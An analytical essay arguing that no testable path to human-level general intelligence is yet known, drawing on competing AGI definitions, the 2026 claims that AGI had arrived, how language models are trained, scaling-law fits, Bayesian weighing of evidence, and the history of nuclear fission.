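# Why the Path to Human-Level General Intelligence Is Unknown

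## What human-level general intelligence means and how today's systems are built

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that matches people across a wide range of cognitive work. Several of the largest AI companies say they are trying to build one. Their current systems are large neural networks, chiefly large language models (LLMs), which first learn to predict the next piece of a text and then usually go through further training. These systems write software and solve hard mathematical problems but still make elementary mistakes. Which steps lead from these systems to AGI, and has anyone shown those steps?

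Nobody has described a path to human-level general intelligence, if a path means a sequence of steps specific enough for researchers to test each one. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that his company was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*, reports both this remark and Altman's complaint from about the same time that AGI had become a very sloppy term. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. Yet in April 2026 he still listed continual learning, memory and reliable reasoning as unsolved problems, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He may well be right that researchers will solve them soon, but his forecast does not specify the steps for doing so.

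If AGI already existed, the path to it would be known, since its builders would have found it. Several prominent people said in 2026 that AGI does exist, but whether they are right depends heavily on what they mean by the term.

### Three kinds of definition

Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student, coined the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper for a nanotechnology conference, but few people noticed. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, independently came up with the same phrase in the early 2000s. According to Kahn, Legg and his collaborators wanted a name for programs that could address many kinds of problem, because machine learning programs at the time each did one thing. The name stuck, but people have never agreed on what it means.

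One family of definitions is based on economic work. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, uses a similar definition, describing systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. The RAND version is a little easier to satisfy, since equalling people is enough. These definitions are attractive because they connect AGI to things that economists can observe. But Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, pointed out to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that what counts as valuable work depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. The threshold for AGI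 could therefore move even if the systems themselves stayed the same.

Surveys of AI researchers often ask instead about "high-level machine intelligence", which Sarma and colleagues summarise as machines that outperform humans at every task. This is a much harsher standard. A single kind of task at which people still win keeps the machine below the bar, however many jobs it can do. (Elsewhere in the same study the term covers machines that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical human, which is a far lower bar under the same name. Anyone quoting a forecast for it should check which wording the respondents saw.)

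In 2019 François Chollet, a machine-learning researcher, proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and he rejects counting the tasks it can do. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) explains his reasoning that a developer can raise a system's score on any given task with enough data or narrow tuning, which makes the score a poor guide to how the system would cope with something new. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's benchmarks, accordingly defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". On this view, a machine that had mastered every existing profession after training on most of the internet might still not qualify as AGI if it needed a thousand times more practice than a person to master the next one.

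Two recent attempts to measure AGI fall between the task-based standards and Chollet's. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and his co-authors divided human cognition into ten domains and compared AI systems with a well-educated adult; GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57%. Researchers at Google DeepMind also chose ten faculties, including learning and memory, and suggested that AGI requires at least the median human level in all ten. Under that rule, a system that excels at mathematics but can't form lasting memories would not qualify, and Kahn reports that the DeepMind group found this kind of uneven profile in current models.

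Depending on which of these standards is used, AGI may already exist, be a few years off, or not arrive until the next century. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that "we got AGI when we started to have language", because the early language models could already do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. His standard is generality regardless of skill, so it includes the first LLMs, which were general but not very good, and excludes a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. Ethan Mollick defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he judges a new Anthropic model to be "almost" there, and concedes that his definition leaves out most actual jobs. The 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues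 cite forecast high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, by 2116.

### The claims that AGI has arrived

The most careful of the 2026 claims came in a February comment in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they don't require perfection, mastery of every task or superhuman ability, because no individual human meets those requirements. They also see no reason why an intelligent system must have a body or work the way a brain does. They then sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation and literacy, for which they can cite a March 2025 experiment where judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The next is expert performance, such as olympiad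 gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They hold that leading LLMs have met all but the highest tier, which very few people meet either. They conclude that if individual humans have general intelligence, LLMs have it too.

It is fair to ask that we judge machines by the same evidence of intelligence we accept from people, and this standard rules out some bad objections. For example, if false memories don't disqualify people from having general intelligence, hallucination alone can't disqualify machines.

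But the same evidence may not support the same conclusion in both cases. When a teenager wins an olympiad medal, we infer a great deal that the examiners never tested, such as that she could learn a new job over a few months, because in people these abilities tend to occur together. We need evidence that they also occur together in a machine that is built very differently and trained on far more text than a person ever reads. The comment rightly objects that industry leaders demand "instant learning" of machines, which is more than we ask of any person. But learning as fast as a person does is a more modest demand, and exam results don't settle whether LLMs meet it. The comment makes a good case under a definition based on breadth of performance, but leaves the question open under Chollet's.

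Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has made the claim more loosely. In March the podcaster Lex Fridman proposed an unusual test for AGI, whether an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang replied, "I think we've achieved AGI," and added that Fridman had not said the company must stay that valuable. Later in the same conversation, he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero percent.

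In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He was giving a personal view; OpenAI did not officially call the model AGI, according to Android Authority. Huang then wrote that AGI had arrived with Astra, this time without the billion-dollar test. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. Both also have money at stake, a concern the critic Gary Marcus raised about Huang, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. Their financial interest doesn't make the claim false, but it does mean the claim needs support beyond their authority, and they gave none that bears on a stated definition.

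ARC Prize gave the most informative answer, because Astra had just done extremely well on its benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player must work out both the rules and the goal. In its most favourable set-up, Astra solved nearly everything and generally needed fewer moves than the median human tester. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls this a major milestone but adds, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The foundation had warned at the benchmark's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, which the real world mostly lacks. If AGI means being able to learn *any* skill a human can acquire, efficient learning in a set of small games is evidence for it, but those games test only a small part of that range.

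Some of the other rebuttals are weaker than they sound. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales confidently predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, but he gave no example. The economist Basil Halperin, who also denies that AGI is here, described sitting for three hours beside an AI that was moving his playlists between music services, but that AI was GPT-5.6, an earlier model. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, drew up a ten-point list to make the "well-educated adult" standard concrete. Roytburg reports that the list includes writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Chen and his co-authors could fairly object, since hardly any well-educated adults can do that.

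On 22 November 2026 Elon Musk declared that "undeniable superintelligence" had arrived, after an Anthropic researcher announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made together with the company's model Claude. Musk did not say which system he meant. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award laureate and long-standing critic of LLMs, replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, as El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* recounts. Musk was judging intelligence by a feat of mathematics, while LeCun was judging it by a physical skill and the amount of practice needed to learn it.

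### How developers make a current system

Much of the dispute turns on how these systems come to have their abilities, so the process is worth going through in order.

It starts with *pretraining*. A neural network is a very long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. Developers cut a huge body of text into short pieces called tokens and run the network over it. At each point the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training program computes an error, the loss:

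$$L = -\log p(\text{the token that actually came next})$$

If the network gave the right token a probability of 1, the loss is zero. At a probability of one half it is about 0.7, and at one in a hundred about 4.6. The program then works out, for each weight $w$, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

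where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent. Repeated over trillions of tokens, it yields a network that predicts text well. Nobody enters grammar or geography by hand. The network picks up a good deal of both because text is hard to predict without them, which is why Agüera y Arcas thinks next-word prediction is a special task, one that opens the way to most others.

The next stage is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts it towards the attempts that earn reward. For a programming problem, the model might write many solutions. An automatic checker runs each one, and the training program makes outputs like those that passed more likely. For tasks without a checker, developers can use human ratings or another model's judgement. Unlike pretraining, which pulls the network towards text that people have already written,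 reinforcement learning can strengthen a method that appears in no document. OpenAI describes Astra as the product of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (getting a model to do what its users intend). Axios reports that the company's largest training run so far used more than 100,000 specialised chips, and that other AI models played a significant part in supervising it.

Developers can improve a trained model's performance by giving it time to reason. The model writes out intermediate steps before answering, and each extra token adds computation without changing the weights. The effect can be large. Under ARC Prize's standard conditions, Astra scored 17.5% at the "low" reasoning setting and 62.7% at the maximum, although it scored higher at "none" than at "low".

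A model can also use *tools*. Software around it, which engineers call a harness, passes its requests to a search engine or a code interpreter and returns the results. In one of ARC Prize's trials, Astra could run code while it played a maze game with guards, though the human testers had no code interpreter. It wrote a program to find routes, then others for combat, for moving patrols, and for checking its predictions against what happened on the board. ARC Prize describes such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

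A model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so nothing that happens in a conversation changes the network. Anything the model learns during use is kept in the text it is currently working with, or in notes that the harness saves and shows it later. When Astra worked out the rules of an unfamiliar game, that knowledge was in its notes and working. A fresh copy without them would have to start over, whereas a person who learns a game keeps the skill. Whether good enough notes can substitute for that kind of learning matters a great deal under Chollet's definition and less under OpenAI's.

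### Two questions inside one disagreement

The central dispute, which Sarma and colleagues call the "capability crux", is whether applying more computing power and data to the existing kinds of network will be enough to reach AGI, or whether AGI needs fundamentally new approaches. They ask separately whether present trends will continue and whether those trends lead to AGI. The most important of these trends are the scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it.

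Whether the scaling trend will continue and whether it can lead to general intelligence are separate questions. The loss might keep falling at the predicted rate for another decade while the systems remain poor at whatever general intelligence requires beyond prediction. Or the approach might be right in principle but stall because developers run out of good text or money. The fact that the curves have held over many orders of magnitude is evidence that they will continue, and a critic who replies that LLMs don't understand cause and effect hasn't contradicted it. People in this debate often talk past each other because they are answering different questions.

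RAND discloses that language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) drafted most of the study, while its human authors directed the work, checked the facts and revised the text. The human reviewers caught invented citations and overstated claims in the drafts. Because of this, and because the study synthesizes other people's work, its two-part framing is best read as a way to organize the argument, not as evidence for either side.

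The map does help in deciding what evidence to look for. Sarma and colleagues expect the most informative evidence to come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more, and they note that both camps already predict better benchmark scores from those runs. The test that would distinguish between the camps is whether the improvement carries over to new kinds of tasks, including long problems with many steps and problems that require causal reasoning. Sarma and colleagues say that nobody yet has a reliable way to tell real generalisation from sophisticated interpolation between known examples.

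## How a plausible hypothesis differs from evidence for a path

It may well be true that larger models will reach AGI, or that machines must first learn to predict the effects of their own actions, but no demonstration has yet settled either claim, so both are untested hypotheses. Untested hypotheses can still differ greatly in how much support they have, and people in this debate often present a weak kind of support as a strong one.

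### Five grades of support

The usual kinds of support, from weakest to strongest, are an existence proof, a result about what is possible in principle, a small demonstration, a trend that holds over orders of magnitude, and a success, predicted in advance, on the target ability.

The human brain shows that a physical system can have general intelligence. Optimists add that evolution produced the brain through a slow and wasteful search, so the obstacles can't be too many or too hard for engineers who can plan ahead. This is a fair reason to think the goal is reachable. But it was just as good a reason in 1956, so we can't use it to estimate whether the wait is five years or a hundred.

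An existence proof also leaves open how the thing works. In the 1980s many AI researchers were sure they could write common sense down as facts and rules, since people had obviously solved the problem somehow. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, argued in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* that this didn't follow, because people may rely on practised skill rather than a store of common-sense facts.

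The best-known in-principle result about neural networks is the universal approximation theorem. Take any continuous function $f$ on a closed and bounded region, and any error $\varepsilon > 0$. Then some network $g$, with a single hidden layer of enough suitable units, satisfies

$$|f(x) - g(x)| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the region.}$$

If doing a job amounts to such a function from what a worker perceives to what she does, then some network can do the job approximately. But the theorem doesn't give a method for finding the weights or limit the number of examples needed. A designer can represent any function of 50 yes-or-no inputs by giving one hidden unit to each possible combination of inputs, but that takes $2^{50}$ units, more than a quadrillion. Someone also has to supply the right answer for every combination, so the network itself learns nothing. According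 to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, many early AI researchers made a similar leap from Alan Turing's work. Turing had proved how much his abstract machines could compute, and they took this as proof that logic could capture all of intelligence.

A small demonstration at least shows that a particular method works on something. Around 1970, Terry Winograd at MIT wrote SHRDLU, a program that obeyed commands in a limited form of English about a simulated world of blocks. Researchers hoped to make such "microworlds" gradually more realistic and then combine them until they approached the everyday world. They never managed it, and Winograd lost faith in the approach. Dreyfus and Dreyfus think the plan was hopeless because real activities such as business or theatre make sense only against a background of shared human concerns, which the blocks lacked. The number of possible sequences of steps also grows exponentially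 with the length of a problem. If a program has ten options at each step, a five-step problem has 100,000 possible sequences and a twenty-step problem has $10^{20}$. A method that tries every sequence will solve the first problem and fail at the second, and nobody can tell this from watching it solve the first.

A trend over orders of magnitude is better in this respect, because it covers a wide range of scales. Sarma and colleagues count the regularity of scaling laws among the forecasting inputs that carry real predictive signal. The trouble is that the quantity on the vertical axis may not be the one we care about. A forum post called *The Mountaineer’s Fallacy* describes the idea that climbing Everest is a good start on a trip to the moon. The climber really does get closer to the moon, by about 0.002% of the distance. (The discussion also includes a partial defence of the climber: work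 on a neighbouring problem can be the right move when nobody can yet see what the real problem consists of.)

The strongest support for a hypothesis about a path comes when somebody predicts that a stated method will reach a stated threshold on the ability in question, and it then does. In one modest example, OpenAI's researchers forecast GPT-4's success rate on a set of short programming problems before they finished training it. They extrapolated from much smaller models and came close. This is good evidence that they understood how the method improves at writing short programs, but hardly any evidence that the method can learn a new profession.

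Predictions about general intelligence have mostly been too vague to score. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes Shane Legg's 2008 prediction that "Human level AI will be passed in the mid-2020s". The date may turn out to be close, but the quoted remark includes no method or test, so people who disagree about whether AGI is here will also disagree about whether Legg was right. Sarma and colleagues complain that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking anyone's record.

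I wouldn't treat the order as strict.

 A small demonstration of the very ability at issue can be worth more than a long trend in something else.

### How far an observation should move the odds

Numbers make these differences easier to see. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that current methods are enough for AGI, and let $E$ be something we observe. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, is

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

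The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Odds of $r$ to 1 correspond to a probability of $r/(1+r)$.

Suppose, for illustration, that we start at even odds that current methods are enough, and a new model then gets a better score on a hard exam. Suppose also that a better score was 95% likely if current methods are enough and 90% likely if they aren't. The ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so the probability that current methods are enough rises from 50% to 51%.

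Suppose instead that a model learns unfamiliar games at the rate people do, and that this result was 60% likely if current methods are enough and 15% likely if they aren't. The ratio is 4, and the probability that current methods are enough rises to 80%. This result is much better evidence than the exam score, even though it was less likely to occur if current methods are enough, because it was four times as likely in that case as it was if they aren't.

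The estimate for the exam score is as high as 90% even if current methods aren't enough, because a system can do well on an exam in many ways that don't require general intelligence. Mitchell describes "shortcut learning", in which a network finds statistical patterns that yield the right answers without the skill the test's designers had in mind. She also notes that researchers name tests after the skills they hope to measure. When machines beat the human score on the General Language Understanding Evaluation, headlines announced that machines had surpassed people at understanding language. Sarma and colleagues add that test questions often leak into training data, and that scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) questions whether intelligence-style benchmarks measure anything stable.

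A stalled exam score would have been stronger evidence than a better one. The ratio would have been 0.05/0.10, and the probability would have dropped from 50% to 33%, about the same as the 32% that would have followed failure at the games. So critics can't dismiss every exam result as uninformative, since a long stall would have helped their case considerably. But it would take about 26 better exam scores to match the one result on games, even if the scores were independent, and they aren't when the same training data and techniques produced them all.

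The existence proof and the approximation theorem are even weaker evidence by this measure. Brains exist and the theorem is true whether or not current methods are enough, so each has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. They should change the views only of people who thought that general intelligence was physically impossible, or that networks couldn't represent the required functions.

All of these percentages are open to dispute, especially the 15%. GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC Prize's games looks a lot like the observation in the example, but in its most favourable set-up, the surrounding software helped manage what the model kept in view. Someone who thinks such help can get a system through small games without humanlike learning might replace the 15% with 40%. The ratio would then be 1.5, and the probability would rise only to 60%. The figures also depend on the definition of AGI, since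 quick learning counts for more under Chollet's than under OpenAI's.

People may also be tempted to adjust their figures once they know the result. A critic who would have said 15% beforehand may feel afterwards that the chance was always 50%, and believers can revise their expectations just as conveniently after a failure. Advance predictions are valuable largely because both sides must commit to their figures before they know which ones will suit them.

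### The first step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel coined the term "first step fallacy", and Hubert Dreyfus made it a central part of his criticism of AI. Dreyfus, as quoted by Mitchell, describes it as the belief that researchers have been inching along a continuum with AI at the end, so that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress". Stuart Dreyfus compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Calling a program a first step assumes that the same path leads to the goal. Mitchell finds this "first step" language in later descriptions of the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and GPT-3.

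Early AI offers many examples of what Dreyfus describes. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a simple neural network that learned to sort patterns. The *New York Times* reported in 1958 that the US Navy expected the machine's successors to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce themselves and be conscious of their existence. Rosenblatt called it the first machine "capable of having original ideas". Herbert Simon, who belonged to the rival camp that programmed computers to manipulate symbols by explicit rules, predicted that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. In the 1980s companies put their hopes in expert systems, which applied rules that programmers had drawn from human specialists. These systems often failed in new situations because, as Mitchell explains, the specialists relied on common sense that they had never put into the rules. Japan's large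 Fifth Generation computing project ran into similar trouble.

The same history includes a famous mistake in the other direction. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what networks without hidden layers can compute. The simplest example of their limits takes only a few lines. A unit multiplies two inputs by weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, adds the results, and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold $t$. We want it on when exactly one input is on:

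$$w_1 > t, \qquad w_2 > t, \qquad 0 \le t, \qquad w_1 + w_2 \le t$$

The first two conditions give $w_1 + w_2 > 2t$. Since $t$ is at least zero, $2t$ is at least $t$, which contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights will work. But the problem becomes easy if we add one hidden unit that detects "at least one" and another that detects "both".

Minsky and Papert's mathematics was correct, but they relied on "intuitive judgment" when they said that the extension to many layers was "sterile". They called confirming or rejecting this judgment an important research problem, but few people took it up. Dreyfus and Dreyfus write that by 1970 neural networks were dead as far as AI was concerned, and Rosenblatt had lost his research funding. Interest returned in the 1980s with methods for training several layers. Even then the Dreyfus brothers, who were sympathetic to the approach, thought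 neural networks might just be getting "a deserved chance to fail". Mitchell dates the breakthrough to around 2010, when researchers had huge datasets from the web, fast parallel chips and better training methods.

In the 1960s, critics objected that both camps could solve easy problems but had given no reason to think their methods would extend to hard ones. The objection was fair to both on the evidence of the time, but one of the methods, neural networks, later did extend to many hard problems. Dreyfus was right that an early success is weak evidence, because a method that will stall later is almost as likely to produce one as a method that won't. But the people who dismissed neural networks in 1970 were wrong to conclude from this that the method would stall.

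Dreyfus's own forecasts deserve the same scrutiny. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) divided intelligent activity into four types and predicted that significant developments in two of them "must await computers of an entirely different sort". One of these two types included games too large to search exhaustively, such as chess and Go, and the other included understanding ordinary language. Digital computers have since made enormous progress in both. In a set of lecture slides titled *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) reviews four fields where Dreyfus saw stagnation and judges that neural networks now outperform people at games, translation and pattern recognition, but not at problem solving.

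A defender of Dreyfus can say that he was really attacking explicit rules, and that networks succeeded by doing without them. This defense works fairly well for language and Go but badly for chess, since Deep Blue relied heavily on programmed search. It also doesn't cover his claim that a computer-controlled arm couldn't move fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert (1968) mocked that claim in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, and robots have since played the game. Parts of Mitchell's more careful essay are also out of date. In 2021 she listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, and four years later GPT-4.5 passed for a person.

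### When did physicists know the path to nuclear energy?

The alchemists that Dreyfus's title refers to never turned lead into gold, but physicists eventually did by working on the atomic nucleus. The history of nuclear energy is a useful example because we know when each step happened.

In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine". The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard took this as a personal challenge, according to *The Birth of the Nuclear Age* (Wattenberg, 1993). James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in 1932. Szilard recalled thinking in October 1933 that a chain reaction might be possible with an element that "would emit two neutrons when it swallowed one neutron" (quoted by Atomic Archive). The number of neutrons would double at each step, so one neutron would lead to about $10^{24}$ after 80 doublings.

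Szilard didn't know of any such element. The patent he applied for in 1934 proposed reactions in carbon and beryllium, some of which depended on a hypothetical double neutron, and it mentioned uranium but not as the fuel. He spent years looking for the right element. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that neutrons split uranium. Szilard heard the news in January and hurriedly cancelled his withdrawal.

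Enrico Fermi had already produced the crucial reaction in a laboratory in 1934, when he bombarded uranium with neutrons and split it. He didn't realise this because he believed he had made a new, heavier element. Otto Frisch, one of the physicists who later worked out what was happening, asked in an article with Wheeler why it took seven years to get from the neutron to fission.

When did the path become known? In 1933 Szilard had a correct principle, but nobody could test "find an element that does this" until someone named the element. The discovery of fission identified uranium as the element to test, and an experiment could show whether splitting it releases more neutrons. Szilard remembered Fermi putting the chance at about 10%. On 3 March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn, using radium that Szilard had rented with a borrowed $2,000, saw the neutrons in a single afternoon. The next problem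 was how to slow the neutrons without absorbing too many. The group thought water would work until a visitor, George Placzek, found the flaw in their reasoning, and in July Szilard's calculations pointed to graphite. In his letter to President Roosevelt of 2 August, which the Nuclear Museum reproduces, Einstein wrote that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium had become probable "in the course of the last four months".

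If a path is a sequence of steps specific enough to test, physicists had a path to a sustained nuclear chain reaction by the summer of 1939. They didn't know it would succeed until 2 December 1942, when the Chicago pile produced the first such reaction. The date is from OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history.

A forecaster in 1937 might have reasoned that nobody had a path to nuclear energy, so it must be decades away. She would have been right about the path, but the first reactor was only five years away. Her mistake was to treat the absence of a path as strong evidence of a long wait. That absence was nearly certain if the wait was going to be long, say 99% likely, but it was also quite likely if the wait was going to be short, say 90%, because a path can appear only a few years before the machine does. The likelihood ratio was therefore 1.1, so if she began at even odds, she should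 have moved only to 52% in favour of a long wait.

Nuclear fission turned out well, but it is easy to find cases that have not. Physicists worked out in the late 1930s how fusion powers the sun, and there is still no commercial fusion power station. A forecaster who took that understanding as a sign of imminent success would have been badly wrong.

The lack of a known path to AGI today is probably somewhat stronger evidence against an easily found path than the lack of a known path to nuclear energy was in 1937. Only a handful of people were looking for a chain reaction then, whereas thousands of researchers with enormous budgets now work on AI. If only one easily found idea were missing, somebody would more likely have found it already. But Fermi's uranium experiment is a reason not to rely too heavily on this argument, since he had produced fission four years before anyone recognised it.

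## The case that current methods will be enough

People who expect current methods to reach AGI think that no essential idea is missing, or that ordinary engineering will supply any that is. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, helped document the first scaling laws for language models. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that there has been "a smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities" behind the public swings between excitement and disappointment. He grants that the trend may not continue, but if it does, he expects AI to be better than people at essentially everything within a few years.

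Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, quantified the argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He called it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and wrote that this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph". He estimated that the computing power behind the largest models was growing about threefold a year and that better algorithms provided a similar gain, for a combined improvement of roughly tenfold a year. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", meaning fixes such as reasoning time and tools that bring out ability a model already has. In his view, four years of such progress had taken models from the level of a preschooler (GPT-2) to that of a bright high-school student (GPT-4), and he expected another jump of the same size by 2027.

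*AI 2027* (2025), by a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, turns a similar extrapolation into a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems first master programming and then speed up AI research itself. In this scenario, current methods only have to be good enough to find whatever is missing. The group shortened its forecasts again in November 2026. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the forecasts should be shorter, but unlike the group, he gives less than even odds that a system able to automate all AI research will arrive in 2027.

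Greg Brockman of OpenAI said in 2026 that he was "basically 70 to 80% there" when asked how close AGI was, R&D World reports. The figure is an estimate of progress, not a probability, and he didn't say how to measure that progress. He described AGI as an AI that is still uneven, but whose worst performance is good enough for almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. This definition leaves out physical work and doesn't require the system to learn new skills as quickly as a person.

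### The Bitter Lesson

Much of the confidence behind these forecasts comes from a reading of AI's history. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reviewed 70 years of research in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He attributes this to the falling price of computing. The available computing power hardly changes during the few years of a typical project, so researchers make progress by building in what people know about the problem. Over a slightly longer period, much more computing power becomes available, and a simpler method that can use it overtakes theirs.

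Most computer chess researchers had worked on programs that used human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 used massive search and little of that understanding. Go followed the same course twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods defeated systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers eventually abandoned their hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

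Sutton's essay gives good advice about which methods to bet on, but it doesn't show how far any of them will go. Deep search scaled very well at chess but never became a general intelligence. It also isn't clear that his lesson favours LLMs. He says we want agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". A network trained to predict human writing sounds like the second kind, while reinforcement learning is closer to the first. Sutton has since praised Gary Marcus for arguing that LLMs are limited. R&D World says he "publicly reversed course", but judging by the end of his essay, the change was smaller than that.

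### What the scaling law predicts

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

Here $L$ is the average loss per token on text the model has not seen, $N$ is the number of weights, and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, since nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. $A$ and $B$ scale the loss added by limited model size and limited data, and the exponents $a$ and $b$ set how quickly that added loss shrinks as $N$ and $D$ grow. The fitted values were $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.28$.

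For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, this gives

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7 \times 10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4 \times 10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, checked the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024). They recovered the data points from a figure in the original paper and found that the published constants fitted them poorly. The stated margins of error were also far too narrow: they would have needed more than 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably made fewer than 500. Epoch's own values were $E = 1.82$, $A = 482$, $B = 2085$, $a = 0.348$ and $b = 0.366$. The two sets of constants give these losses:

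| | DeepMind's constants | Epoch's constants |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| Twice the weights | 1.919 | 1.956 |
| Twice the tokens | 1.908 | 1.957 |
| Twice both | 1.890 | 1.940 |
| Unlimited weights and tokens | 1.690 | 1.817 |

The correction hardly changes the prediction for this model, but it does change how much further scaling can help. Scaling can still lower the loss by 0.25 with DeepMind's constants, but by only 0.16 with Epoch's. Doubling both inputs takes about four times the computing power and lowers the loss by less than 0.05 with either set of constants.

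Small differences in loss can still matter a great deal. DeepMind had earlier built Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights trained on 300 billion tokens, using about the same computing power as the smaller model in the example. The original formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99. DeepMind then trained the smaller model, which has 70 billion weights, and called it Chinchilla. It answered 67.6% of questions correctly on an exam covering 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. The formula had helped the researchers make better use of a fixed amount of computing power, even for a model more than four times larger than any they had used to fit it.

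Marcus objects that scaling laws are only empirical observations, like Moore's law, "and Moore's Law ran out". He is right that nothing guarantees they will keep holding. But Moore's law held for decades before it slowed, so the comparison gives little reason to expect scaling to stop in any particular year.

### From lower loss to general ability

The formula predicts only the loss. If Aschenbrenner's tenfold yearly growth continued for four years and went equally into weights and tokens, each would grow a hundredfold, and the loss in the example would fall from 1.94 to about 1.75. No one can tell from that loss whether such a model could run a laboratory.

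One reason is that the loss is an average over every token, and most tokens don't require much reasoning. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on difficult reasoning, and the probability a model gives to the right token in those places rises from 10% to 90%. This would be a huge improvement in reasoning, but the average loss would fall by only $\ln 9 / 1000$, or about 0.002. Doubling the weights and the data lowers the loss by about twenty times as much, and in principle all of that could come from better knowledge of names, phrases and formatting. The loss also measures prediction only on text like the training text, so it doesn't show how well a model performs on a kind of problem that nobody has written about.

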